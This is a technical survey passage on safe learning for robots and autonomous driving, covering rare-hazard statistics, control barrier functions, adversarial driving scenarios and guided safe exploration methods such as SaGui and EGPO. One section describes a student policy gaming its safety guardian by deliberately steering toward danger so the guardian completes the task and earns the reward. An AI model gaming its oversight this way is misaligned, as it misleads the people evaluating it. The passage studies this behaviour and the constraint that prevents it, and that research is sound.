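If a situation occurs with probability $p$ in each independent episode, the chance of at least one example in $n$ episodes is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance,

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}$$

With $p = 1/10{,}000$, that is about 30,000 episodes for one example. If the agent needs 120 examples to learn the right response, collecting them takes 1.2 million episodes on average, or 200,000 hours of driving at ten minutes per episode.

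Covering every hazard takes more episodes when there are many kinds. If there are 100 hazards, each with a probability of one in 10,000 per episode, a dataset of 10,000 episodes will lack about 37 of them on average. A dataset of 30,000 episodes has a 95% chance of containing any particular hazard, but only about a 0.6% chance of containing all 100. It takes about 76,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of containing all 100.

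The same equation applies to testing. Suppose a fixed policy completes $N$ independent episodes without a failure. If its true failure probability were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^N$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/N$. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/N$, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand episodes without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes three million. The tester has to start the count again whenever further training changes the policy.

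Even many episodes without a failure can provide little evidence about how the robot handles a particular hazard. In 30,000 episodes, the robot meets the running child about three times. If it stops correctly all three times, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate *in that situation* is still 63%. A robot that fails 63% of the time has a 5% chance of passing three such tests ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$).

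### Covering the safe region and its edge

Control theory offers a precise statement of how much data would be enough. A control barrier function $h$ assigns a number to each state $x$ of a system. States with $h(x)\ge 0$ form the region to certify as safe. If $F(x,a)$ is the rate at which the state changes under action $a$, every state must have some available action for which

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot F(x,a)\;\ge\;-\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr)$$

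The left side is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Well inside the safe region, $h$ may fall, but at the edge, where $h=0$, some action must stop it from falling further. A controller that always picks such an action never leaves the region. For a robot driving towards the stairs, $h$ could be its distance from them minus its stopping distance.

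Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn $h$ from data instead of deriving it by hand. They assume the system's dynamics are known and use two sets of samples. The expert supplies safe states with actions, and the states must densely cover the region to be certified. A computer samples the second set from a layer around that region, where no expert actions are needed. The algorithm then looks for a smooth function that is positive at the expert's states (except in a buffer near the edge), is negative in the surrounding layer, and satisfies the inequality above with the expert's actions.

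Their theorem extends these conditions from the samples to the states between them. If $h$ is at least $\gamma$ at a sample and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then $h$ is at least $\gamma - L\varepsilon$ at any state within distance $\varepsilon$ of that sample. This bound is non-negative if $\varepsilon\le\gamma/L$. Similar limits apply to the samples in the surrounding layer and to the inequality on the rate of change. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $L=1$, every state in the part to be certified must lie within 0.1 of a sample.

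Covering a region of width $r$ in $d$ dimensions with samples spaced $\varepsilon$ apart takes on the order of $(r/\varepsilon)^d$ samples, so the number grows exponentially with the dimension. If the width is 1 and the spacing is 0.1, that is 100 samples in two dimensions and a million in six. Robey and colleagues note that experts use only part of the possible range, which reduces $r$. Halving the range in all six dimensions would cut the million samples to 15,625.

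The researchers checked all the conditions of their theorem in a two-dimensional example. They also tested the method on two simulated aircraft, a six-dimensional problem, using demonstrations from a computer controller started in 400 random positions and from people playing a video game. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to systems with bounded errors in the model and the measurements, and tested it with camera images in the CARLA driving simulator. Their guarantee still depends on how dense the data is. More recent work on the idea includes *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025).

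Robey and colleagues' method certifies as safe only places close to the demonstrations, and it treats the layer just outside them as unsafe even if it is harmless. They also advise experts to demonstrate how to move away from the unsafe region, which an operator who always keeps to the middle of a corridor doesn't do.

### Searching driving logs for rare cases

Driving companies have enough recordings to search for rare situations instead of waiting for them. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of logs from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total, or one mile in 3,000. This is the share that met Waymo's criteria for "long-tail" driving, which include construction zones and complicated junctions, so it isn't an accident rate. Seyam, Wiederer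 and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, nevertheless cite it as the share of driving *time* spent in safety-critical interactions.

The public dataset has 4,021 segments in 11 categories. Of these, 2,037 are for training, an average of 185 per category. The debris category alone includes animals, broken glass, flooded roads and roadside fires, so some hazards may have only a few examples. Training on these segments raised the score of Waymo's baseline model from 7.14 to 7.22, on a scale where human raters give 10 to the best driving.

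Other datasets define rarity differently. *nuReasoning* (2026) has a vision-language model rate each clip from 1 to 10, with a lower score if an unusual object has no effect on how the car drives. This rule is sensible for training a policy, which learns little from a clip of a strange vehicle in the opposite lane if the driver carried on as normal. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) notes that some researchers select clips by variation in the car's path and others by classes such as construction zones.

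Searching makes better use of existing recordings, but it cannot find an event that no car has recorded. The recordings also contain whatever the driver did, good or bad, and usually only one response to each event.

### Taking the expert off course

Disturbing the expert during recording is one way to obtain recoveries. Software adds small random errors to the expert's steering and the expert corrects them, so the dataset pairs states slightly off the usual path with the right action. Simchowitz and colleagues describe such noise as one remedy for growing errors with continuous actions.

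Noise mostly covers small deviations. If the robot's sideways deviation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cm, it will be 25 cm or more off to a given side in only about one recorded moment in 3.5 million. Noise strong enough to bring the robot to the stairs regularly would sometimes push it down them. Noise also doesn't produce external events, such as a child running out of a doorway.

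The operator could instead place the robot near the edge and record it backing away. This gives direct evidence of how to recover. The recording should begin only once the robot is in position, because a cloned policy would otherwise learn to approach the edge as well. This method only covers situations that someone has thought of in advance and can stage safely. Seyam and colleagues note that safety, cost and law rule out staging dangerous traffic situations on a large scale.

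Synthetic perturbations avoid the physical risk. Software takes a real recording, moves the vehicle to a position it never occupied, adjusts the camera images, and supplies a path back. The expert never drove that path, so the quality of the path depends on the software. The surrounding traffic also stays as it was recorded, so the method only covers errors made by the vehicle itself.

### Simulated near-accidents

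A simulator can make other vehicles behave dangerously without hurting anyone. *TaCarla* (2026) provides 2.85 million frames of varied scenarios simulated in CARLA, on the grounds that existing planning datasets mostly show cars driving forward. Seyam and colleagues investigated which simulated dangers help, using two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, which turn camera images into a path for the car. In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions on their test, the planner had detected the other vehicle beforehand but did not respond correctly.

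They generated training scenes for each planner as follows:

1. They built a fast stand-in for the planner. It contains the planner's own decision-making part but takes a simple overhead description of the scene instead of video.
2. They searched for steering and acceleration that would take another vehicle into the path the stand-in was about to choose.
3. They calculated an escape path for each attack, and discarded the 15% of attacks from which no path escaped with at least 4 metres of clearance after a one-second delay.
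4. They turned 50 of the remaining scenes into realistic video and trained the real planner to follow the escape paths.

The researchers compared these scenes with other kinds of extra training data, using 50 scenes of each kind. The table gives the collision rates in NeuroNCAP, a simulator in which the planner drives through situations designed to cause a crash.

| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
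|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Perturbed position with a path back | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary or oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Close passes, with the original path as the label | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Perturbations helped only a little. For DiffusionDrive, their 2.8-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.7 points across three training runs, so it may be due to chance. Close passes did not help DiffusionDrive, perhaps because the car in their labels doesn't react. The targeted attacks roughly halved both collision rates and left normal driving largely unchanged.

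The best training data for one planner were not the best for the other. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell only to 30.8% when it trained on attacks aimed at SparseDrive. This fits the definition of coverage, in which a dataset is adequate for a particular policy. A developer who replaces the policy may therefore need to generate new scenes.

The remaining collision rates of 12% and 19% come from situations built to be dangerous, so they don't directly measure crashes per mile. The evidence also comes from only one test simulator. Each training scene has a single attacking vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists, and the stand-in for DiffusionDrive predicted only 54% of the real planner's collisions on ordinary recorded scenes. In a separate comparison on the scripted scenes, teaching DiffusionDrive just to brake hard worked almost as well as teaching it the calculated escapes (33.1% against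 30.8%). Seyam and colleagues attribute this to the absence of cross traffic. Simulation can supply many examples, but only of dangers that the simulator can represent and the search can find.

### Learning from unsafe trajectories

An offline dataset can include failures as well as good behaviour. Lu and colleagues mention an earlier project in which a drone crashed in many different ways to collect negative examples, and combining these with good data produced more robust policies. Plain cloning would imitate the crashes, so learning from them requires a reward, a safety cost or some other label that marks the bad outcomes.

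A dataset can include many failures and still cover good behaviour well. If half the data come from the best policy and half from failures, the best policy visits each state and action at most twice as often as the dataset does, so Rashidinejad and colleagues' ratio, $C$, is at most 2. In their analysis, the shortfall from the best policy is then on the order of $\sqrt{C/N}$ for $N$ samples, so doubling $C$ roughly doubles the data required for the same shortfall. Their "pessimistic" algorithm lowers its estimate for any action with little data, so it tends to avoid unfamiliar actions. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) supplements expert demonstrations with other offline data, and its guarantee depends on how well those extra data cover what the expert does.

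A record of the robot falling down the stairs shows that driving forward was wrong, but it may not show whether to brake, turn or reverse. If no run in the dataset contains the right response, the ratio for a safe policy is unbounded. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that no algorithm can then be guaranteed to do better than the policy that produced the data. Pessimism helps little if every available action is unfamiliar.

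People can label unsafe behaviour without anyone carrying it out. For each critical moment, Xu and colleagues had raters choose three possible paths for the car and score them from 0 to 10. The three included at least one acceptable path and often an unsafe one. Waymo released these ratings for the dataset's 479 validation segments. The raters judge what would have happened, which is easier for an obvious collision than for a chain of reactions from other drivers.

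### Adding rewards to imitation

Reward training can provide a signal in places where demonstrations are scarce. Lu and colleagues tested this at Waymo in 2022 with more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their method maximises

$$J_r(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\bigl[\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

where $D$ is the set of human demonstrations and $\lambda$ sets the weight on imitation. The reward penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge. In familiar states, the policy learns from both terms, and in unfamiliar ones mainly from the reward.

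The researchers used a classifier to rank ten-second segments by the likelihood of a collision or near-miss. The table shows the share of test segments with a collision or a departure from the road, for policies trained on the hardest 10% of the data. MGAIL is an imitation method that trains policies in simulation. Progress is the distance travelled along the route relative to the human driver's distance.

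| Method | Hardest 1% | All segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combined method had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL on the hardest segments. Across all segments, MGAIL did slightly better, but the difference was about as large as the variation between runs. The combined method also made less progress, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly.

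The choice of training data mattered too. On the hardest 1% of test segments, plain cloning failed 9.74% of the time when trained on the full dataset and 5.79% when trained on the hardest 10%. Training on only the hardest 1% raised that rate to 7.66%, and the failure rate over all test segments rose from 3.64% to 6.85%. A dataset of only dangerous moments doesn't cover ordinary driving.

More recent results suggest that the choice of reward matters. On Waymo's 2025 leaderboard, Poutine, a model trained with the human ratings as its reward, scored 7.99. AutoVLA, which used closeness to the recorded path as its reward, scored 7.56, below the 7.74 of HMVLM, which had no reward training. The models also differed in their training data, so the reward may not account for the differences in score. The score is also a poor measure of catastrophe, because the models' paths are never driven and a path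 far from all three rated ones receives 4 whether it is odd but harmless or would kill someone.

In Lu and colleagues' simulator, other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined method. In 15 of them, another road user hit the car after the car had left the recorded path, though a real driver might have braked. The reward also contained no penalty for running a red light, so the policy had to learn that rule from the demonstrations.

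## How does a pre-trained guide keep a student safe while it learns?

Unlike a fixed dataset, a guide can supply an action in any state the student reaches, although the action may be poor if the state is new to the guide. The guide must be trained before anyone knows what the student's task will be. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes SaGui, a method in which the guide learns only to move around safely. The guide then takes control when the student gets into an unsafe situation, and the student earns extra reward for acting as the guide would.

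### Training a guide without a task

The guide learns in a "source task", a simulator or laboratory where accidents are acceptable. This environment reports safety costs but gives no reward for any particular job. A guide that only had to avoid costs could stand still, so Yang and colleagues add a bonus for movement and another for varied behaviour:

$$\max_{\pi_g}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl(\lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi_g(\cdot\mid s_t))\bigr)\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_g)\le d_{\text{source}}$$

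Here $p_t$ is the robot's position, $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the guide's policy $\pi_g$ (a measure of how unpredictable its actions are), and $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy. A guide for the delivery robot would learn to wander around a mock-up of the building without hitting anything or falling. The guide would not learn to deliver parcels, but it could help train robots for delivery, cleaning or patrol.

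The movement bonus is a crude way to encourage exploration, since a robot can also earn it by driving in circles. The researchers concede that it does not explicitly promote exploration, but in their tests it led the guide to cover a wider area.

### Rewarding the student for agreeing with the guide

Once the real task is known, a new student starts learning it. The guide's behaviour passes to the student through distillation, which means training one policy to resemble another. At each step the student receives the task reward plus a term for agreement with the guide:

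$$r(s,a)+\lambda\,\log\pi_g\bigl(a\mid\Xi(s)\bigr)$$

The function $\Xi$ translates the student's state into one the guide understands, for example by leaving out the delivery address. The logarithm is strongly negative for actions the guide would rarely take. (The student also has an entropy bonus, which keeps its behaviour varied.)

The weight $\lambda$ is the same multiplier that penalises safety cost, so it is high while the student exceeds the cost limit and falls as the student becomes safe. Training therefore pushes the student strongly to copy the guide at first, then focuses more on the task as $\lambda$ falls.

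Suppose that near the stairs the guide brakes with probability 0.6 and drives forward with probability 0.01. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 4.1. The student's penalty for driving forward is therefore 8.2 larger than for braking with $\lambda = 2$, but only 0.41 larger with $\lambda = 0.1$. If driving forward brings 1 more unit of task reward, the extra penalty outweighs that reward only with $\lambda = 2$.

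Unlike a fixed penalty, this falling weight lets the student drop the guide's harmless habits, such as aimless wandering. However, $\lambda$ is a single number for the whole task, so once the student is safe on average, the incentive to copy the guide disappears in every situation, including rare ones that the student still handles badly.

### Two ways to share control

The agreement term takes effect only as the student learns, so an untrained student still needs protection. Yang and colleagues compare two rules for deciding whether the guide or the student acts.

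Under *linear decay*, the guide acts with a probability that starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each round of training. At first the gate usually selects the guide or the student at every step, and later it usually selects one of them for a whole episode. The schedule does not depend on how dangerous the situation is. The student collects little data from its own behaviour early on, and later acts alone for entire episodes whether or not it has become safe.

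Under *control-switch*, the student starts every episode and keeps control until it incurs a safety cost. The guide then acts until the episode ends. The guide's involvement therefore adapts to the student, and a student that incurs no cost is never interrupted. The algorithm stores the two policies' experience separately and draws 75% of its training samples from the student's store.

Learning from the guide's experience can destabilise training, because the guide takes actions that the student would seldom choose. SaGui therefore multiplies each sample's influence on the student's training by a clipped importance ratio:

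$$\min\Bigl(\max\Bigl(\frac{\pi_s(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)},\,0.1\Bigr),\,2\Bigr)$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the student and $\pi_b$ is whichever policy acted. The ratio is 1 for the student's own actions. If the guide brakes with probability 0.8 and the student would have done so with probability 0.4, the sample gets half weight. If the student's probability is 0.04, the ratio is 0.05 and clipping raises it to 0.1. Clipping also lowers a ratio of 5 to 2, so a few samples cannot dominate an update. However, it makes the correction for the difference between the two policies imperfect. Rescue manoeuvres that the student would almost never try still get the least weight, although the lower limit keeps that weight from falling below 0.1.

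### When the guide's safety carries over

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the source task is also safe in the target task, under three conditions:

- Both tasks have the same actions.
- The source task's cost limit is no higher than the target's.
- The mapping $\Xi$ preserves expected safety cost, so two target states that look the same to the guide must have the same expected cost for each action and subsequent policy.

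Write $Q_c(s,a)$ for the expected safety cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the guide afterwards. The third condition makes this quantity equal in the two tasks, and the result follows:

$$Q_c^{\text{target}}(s,a)=Q_c^{\text{source}}(\Xi(s),a)\le d_{\text{source}}\le d_{\text{target}}$$

A heavy parcel can break the third condition. Suppose the guide was trained on an empty robot and learned to always brake one metre from the stairs. The empty robot needs 0.75 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. With a heavy parcel, it brakes half as hard and needs 1.5 metres. The guide's state includes position and speed but not weight, so the guide can't tell that the robot is loaded. It still brakes one metre from the stairs, and the robot goes over the edge.

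Leaving out the delivery address is harmless by comparison, because the address does not change how the guide behaves or how the robot stops. It still violates the condition as the paper states it, because the condition covers *every* policy in the target task, and a student that drives towards its destination may pass the stairs for one address and avoid them for another. But the proof requires the condition only for policies that act on the guide's version of the state, so the result still holds.

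The theorem covers only the guide acting alone, not the mixture of student and guide that runs during training. Under control-switch, the guide takes over after the student has incurred a cost, possibly in a state the guide has never encountered. If the guide then incurs as much cost as the limit allows, the episode exceeds the limit by the amount the student had incurred. Yang and colleagues argue that a guide trained to respect the limit from many states will largely prevent this, but that is a practical argument outside the theorem.

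### What happened in Safety Gym

The researchers tested SaGui in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas and fragile vases. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds in three environments. Each unsafe interaction incurred a cost of 1, and episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps.

| Environment | Robot | Obstacles | What moves between episodes | Cost limit |
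|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | 1 hazard | No objects | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | The goal | 8 |
| Dynamic | Point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | All objects | 25 |

Two standard constrained algorithms trained from scratch, SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, broke the limit early in training. They eventually found safe policies in the two simpler environments but not in the dynamic one. SaGui with control-switch stayed within the limit throughout training in all three, and its final students were safe and performed well without the guide. Linear decay did not reliably keep training safe, and its final policies were weaker, especially in the semi-dynamic and dynamic environments.

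Pre-training did not stop the two standard algorithms from breaking the limit. They first practised moving around safely, with the same movement bonus as the guide, and then continued learning on the target task. Apart from CPO in the static environment, the pre-trained versions ended up no better than those trained from scratch. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of adapting an existing policy to a new reward. SaGui avoids that difficulty by leaving the guide unchanged and training a separate student.

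The ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced one part at a time, help to separate the contributions:

- Without the movement bonus, the guide was safe but explored less, and the student needed more experience to perform well.
- With a fixed weight on agreement, or one that declined on a preset schedule, training was just as safe but the student improved more slowly.
- When only the guide collected data, training was safe but the student did not learn a safe, high-performing policy. When only the student did, it reached a good policy but broke the limit early on.

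So in these tests the early safety came from the gate, and the adaptive weight mainly affected how fast the student learned. The comparisons between students come from the static environment, the easiest of the three, and none of them tests the importance ratio.

SaGui's learning curves also leave out the experience used and the accidents caused in training the guide. Yang and colleagues justify this by noting that one guide can serve many tasks. If training the guide takes a million steps and saves each student 100,000, the total number of steps falls only after the tenth task. For a single task, the method may not save any experience overall, but it may still be worthwhile if accidents matter much less in simulation than in the real world.

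### The first cost comes before the guide

Control-switch suits tasks that set a limit on total safety cost. Under the dynamic environment's limit, a robot can make around 25 unsafe contacts per episode and still count as safe, so the guide can wait until the first one to take over. But control-switch cannot prevent a catastrophe if nothing before it incurs a cost. If the only safety cost is for falling down the stairs, for example, the guide takes over only after the robot has fallen.

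One remedy is to charge a cost for danger as well as for harm. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, do this for simulated lane changes on a motorway, with a method closely related to SaGui. Their cost is

$$c=\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\frac{\text{distance to the other vehicle}}{1.2\text{ seconds}\times\text{speed}}\Bigr)$$

At 20 metres per second, the car should keep 24 metres away, and a gap of 18 metres has a cost of 0.25. The guide takes over for the rest of the episode once the cost passes a threshold, which can happen well before a collision.

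The threshold adapts to the student, rising when the guide has recently controlled less than a chosen share of the steps (5% worked best) and falling otherwise. However, a higher threshold itself reduces takeovers, so once the guide's share is below 5%, the threshold can keep rising to its maximum even if the student has stopped improving. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the mixed policy's reward can differ from the guide's, but they do not claim that their method satisfies the safety constraint.

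The gate can also act on predicted cost, as in the method Wendl and colleagues tested on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five runs, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout training and finished with about twice the reward of its conservative backup policy. A gate can prevent a catastrophe this way only if it switches to the backup while the state is still recoverable.

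### A guardian that checks each action

Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO) can intervene before the student incurs a cost. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) model it on a driving instructor who takes the wheel when a learner is about to do something dangerous. Their "guardian" combines a guide, which they call the expert, with a gate. At each step the student proposes an action $a$, and the gate checks the probability $E(a\mid s)$ that the expert would have chosen it. If this probability is at least a threshold $\eta$, the student's action goes ahead. Otherwise the expert acts, and its action becomes a demonstration for the student. The student can regain control at the next step.

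Suppose there are only a few possible actions, and the expert acts unsafely with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. The expert then gives each unsafe action a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, so a gate with $\eta>\varepsilon$ rejects all of the student's unsafe actions, and the only unsafe actions left are the expert's own.

Steering and braking are continuous, and Peng and colleagues give a more general bound on the expected discounted number of failures:

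$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K_\eta\Bigr)$$

$K_\eta$ is the size of the largest set of actions that the gate permits in any state. Raising $\eta$ tightens the bound but leaves the student less freedom. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $K_\eta = 1$, the bound is 0.012.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the expert is nearly safe in every state, so it excludes environments with states where an accident is already unavoidable. One step of the proof also holds only if the student's probability density never exceeds 1. A student that has settled on one precise steering angle has a much higher density there. If that angle is among the few unsafe ones the gate permits, the student can choose it almost every time.

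### How a student can exploit the guardian

A student can learn to depend on a guardian that always rescues it. Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of 70 for a successful trip and nothing otherwise. Driving by itself, it succeeds half the time and averages 35. If it proposes driving into a wall at every step, the guardian overrides every action and completes the delivery, and the student receives the 70. An algorithm that maximises reward will therefore learn to aim for the wall, and its training results will look excellent because the guardian is doing all the driving.

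In Peng and colleagues' experiments, a student trained without a limit on interventions learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, which made the guardian take over extremely often. When tested without the guardian, the student left the road every time and had a success rate of zero. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), which studies driving with a human mentor, reports the same behaviour and a success rate of 2% when nothing discourages interventions.

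EGPO's answer is to treat interventions as a cost. Writing $\hat c_t = 1$ when the guardian takes over at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, it adds the constraint

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\hat c_t\Bigr]\le C$$

with $C = 20$ in the experiments. A multiplier $\nu$ sets the price of an intervention and rises while the guardian intervenes too often. In the delivery example, a 30-step trip driven entirely by the guardian now earns $70-30\nu$. Once $\nu$ exceeds about 1.17, the student does better by driving itself, even at a 50% success rate.

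The penalty on interventions must respond quickly without overshooting. If it depends only on how far interventions have exceeded the limit in the past, it keeps rising until they fall below the limit, by which time it may be far too high. Peng and colleagues also adjust it for the current excess and how fast that excess is changing, a standard technique called PID control. Without this adjustment, training was very unstable and the student's success rate was 67% instead of 85%.

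The constraint stops the exploit and also teaches the student to act in ways the expert would accept, because the student learns to avoid interventions and the gate intervenes on actions the expert would be unlikely to take. When the researchers set the driving reward to zero, leaving interventions as the only training signal, the student still succeeded in 79% of tests.

### How well EGPO drove

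Peng and colleagues trained their students on 100 generated scenes in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and tested them without the guardian on 50 new ones. Training took about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, and they repeated it with five random seeds. Each collision adds 1 to the cost in the table.

| Policy | Success rate | Cost per test episode |
|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 86% | 1.26 |
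| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| Offline reinforcement learning (CQL) | 72% | 0.24 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 65% | 2.21 |
| Behaviour cloning | 57% | 0.13 |

During training, EGPO kept safety violations close to zero. In tests, it nearly matched the expert's success rate with fewer than half the collisions. Behaviour cloning had even fewer collisions, partly because it drove at 15 km/h, compared with EGPO's 28 km/h. A gate with hand-written rules about distances to other vehicles and the road's edge reduced EGPO's success rate to 57%, since such rules miss many kinds of danger. EGPO needs an expert that can already drive, and a weaker expert made training less safe.

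The team also tried a human guardian, with one person on one map. After 15,000 steps, the student succeeded in 90% of tests, with a total training cost of about 6. SAC-Lagrangian took 185,000 steps to reach 94%, with a training cost of about 450. This trial is little evidence, but the difference in collisions is large.

### Can the student manage without its guide?

Yang and colleagues included a version of EGPO in their Safety Gym tests. It was safe throughout training and earned high rewards while its guardian was available, but its students did not learn to act safely without the guardian. They conclude that such a student may still need the guardian after training, whereas SaGui's student can take full control, and they credit distillation for the difference. The result is more striking because EGPO's guardian was trained on the target task, while SaGui's guide was trained without the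 goal.

However, Yang and colleagues tested a modified version of EGPO. They replaced Peng and colleagues' limit on interventions with their own limit on safety costs, and once the student acted unsafely, the guardian kept control until the end of the episode. In the original driving experiments, removing the limit on interventions reduced the success rate to zero. The comparison is good evidence that a guardian's demonstrations alone may not produce an independent student, but it does not show that the full EGPO method fails to. In MetaDrive, students trained with the full method drove without help.

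The lane-changing study provides some further evidence that a student can outperform a guide that was not trained on the student's task. In medium traffic, the guide alone crashed in about 1% of episodes but drove slowly and earned an average reward of 30. An untrained student crashed in 75%. The trained student matched the guide's crash rate and earned 47, while a student trained with EGPO crashed in 3% and earned 45. Removing the importance ratio, a change not tested in SaGui's own ablations, raised the crash rate from 1% to 5%. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded traffic from a real highway around the student, the student crashed in 9% of episodes, against 11% for EGPO, though the recorded cars could not brake or swerve to avoid it.

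## What happens when the guide is imperfect?

A guide can be imperfect in different ways, and the student needs a different response to each. A guide may be safe but slow, like the lane-changing guide that seldom crashed but earned much less reward than its student. The student should keep such a guide's caution but act faster. Another guide may work well only in the conditions it was tuned for, like a braking controller designed for an empty robot that now carries a heavy parcel. Copying that guide more closely makes the student less safe. A guide may also be a policy cloned from an expert's demonstrations. Such a policy can be unreliable in situations unlike those demonstrations while appearing just as confident there.

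Most research on imperfect guides treats imperfection as low reward and studies how a student can outperform its guide. This does not fully address safety, because a guide can earn little reward and still be the safest policy available.

### Four ways to use a fallible controller

*Choosing by estimated value.* In Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning (IBRL), the guide and the student each propose an action at every step. A critic, which is a learned estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows an action, decides between them:

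$$a=\arg\max_{a'\in\{a_{\text{guide}},\,a_{\text{student}}\}}Q(s,a')$$

In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (IBRL), Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023) clone the guide from demonstrations and then leave it unchanged. The guide and the student each propose an action, and the agent takes the one the critic scores higher. The critic is also trained as if this choice will be made at the next step. The student therefore takes over as its proposals improve, without a preset schedule. In one test on a real robot arm, the researchers placed a foam block at the edge of the camera's view, where no demonstration had started. The cloned guide never lifted it, while the IBRL student succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts.

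In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), the guide acts for the first $h$ steps of an episode and the student acts for the rest. The method starts with a large $h$ and reduces it each time the combined performance reaches a threshold, so the student learns the end of the task first. This helps when reward comes only after a long sequence of correct actions. An agent choosing at random between two actions gets 20 right in a row about once in a million attempts, but if a guide supplies the first 18, the agent has only two left to find. The paper's theory requires the guide to visit the states that the best policy visits, though it may choose poor actions there. The student still acts alone at the end of every episode, even if that part is dangerous.

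In residual learning, the agent executes the guide's action plus a learned correction, clipped to the permitted range. The guide remains part of the controller after training.

*Intervening by estimated value.* Teacher-Student Shared Control, a method from 2023, changes the gate used in EGPO, which rejects any action its expert would be unlikely to choose, including good ones. The newer gate gives the guide control only when the student's action looks worse by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

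$$V_g(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_s}\bigl[Q_g(s,a)\bigr]>\varepsilon$$

$V_g(s)$ is the expected return if the guide acts from state $s$ onwards, and $Q_g(s,a)$ is the expected return if the guide takes over after action $a$ in that state. If both were estimated exactly, each student-controlled step would lose at most $\varepsilon$ on average, so the mixture's expected return would be at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the guide's. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the loss would be at most 1. Because the bound is relative to the guide's return, it guarantees little when the guide performs poorly.

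All of these methods evaluate actions by reward, so in the earlier delivery example the robot would go past the stairs instead of following a cautious guide, even with a perfectly accurate critic.

### Comparing the methods on the same tasks

Researchers introduced these methods on different tasks with different guides. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, May 2026) compared several of them, though not Teacher-Student Shared Control, using the same guides and the same underlying learner, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). Each run lasted one million steps, with 100 random seeds per method on three tasks and 50 on the fourth.

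The tasks were to fly an aircraft in a circle, regulate water levels in four connected tanks, heat a glass furnace, and make a simulated cheetah run. The guides were conventional feedback controllers for the first three and a fixed rhythmic movement pattern for the cheetah. The comparison included two versions of Jump-Start. One gradually shortens the guide's part of each episode, and the other lets the guide act alone at the start of training and then stops using it.

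Berthelot and colleagues also tested their own method, EDGE. It trains several critics and lowers the scores of actions on which they disagree. It then chooses between guide and student at random, with the higher-scoring one more likely to be chosen. The table shows average returns after training, leaving out the top and bottom quarters of runs. The figures for the guides alone are plain averages over 16 to 20 runs.

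| Method | Aircraft | Cheetah | Furnace | Four tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide alone | 4,766 | 291 | 4,315 | 246 |
| SAC with no guide | −6,099 | 666.9 | 5,406 | 243.1 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 813.5 | 5,413 | 239.4 |
| Jump-Start, gradual | 9,291 | 817.5 | 5,405 | 239.0 |
| Jump-Start, guide first | 9,651 | 773.5 | 5,409 | 237.2 |
| Residual learning | 3,211 | 738.8 | 5,424 | 250.4 |
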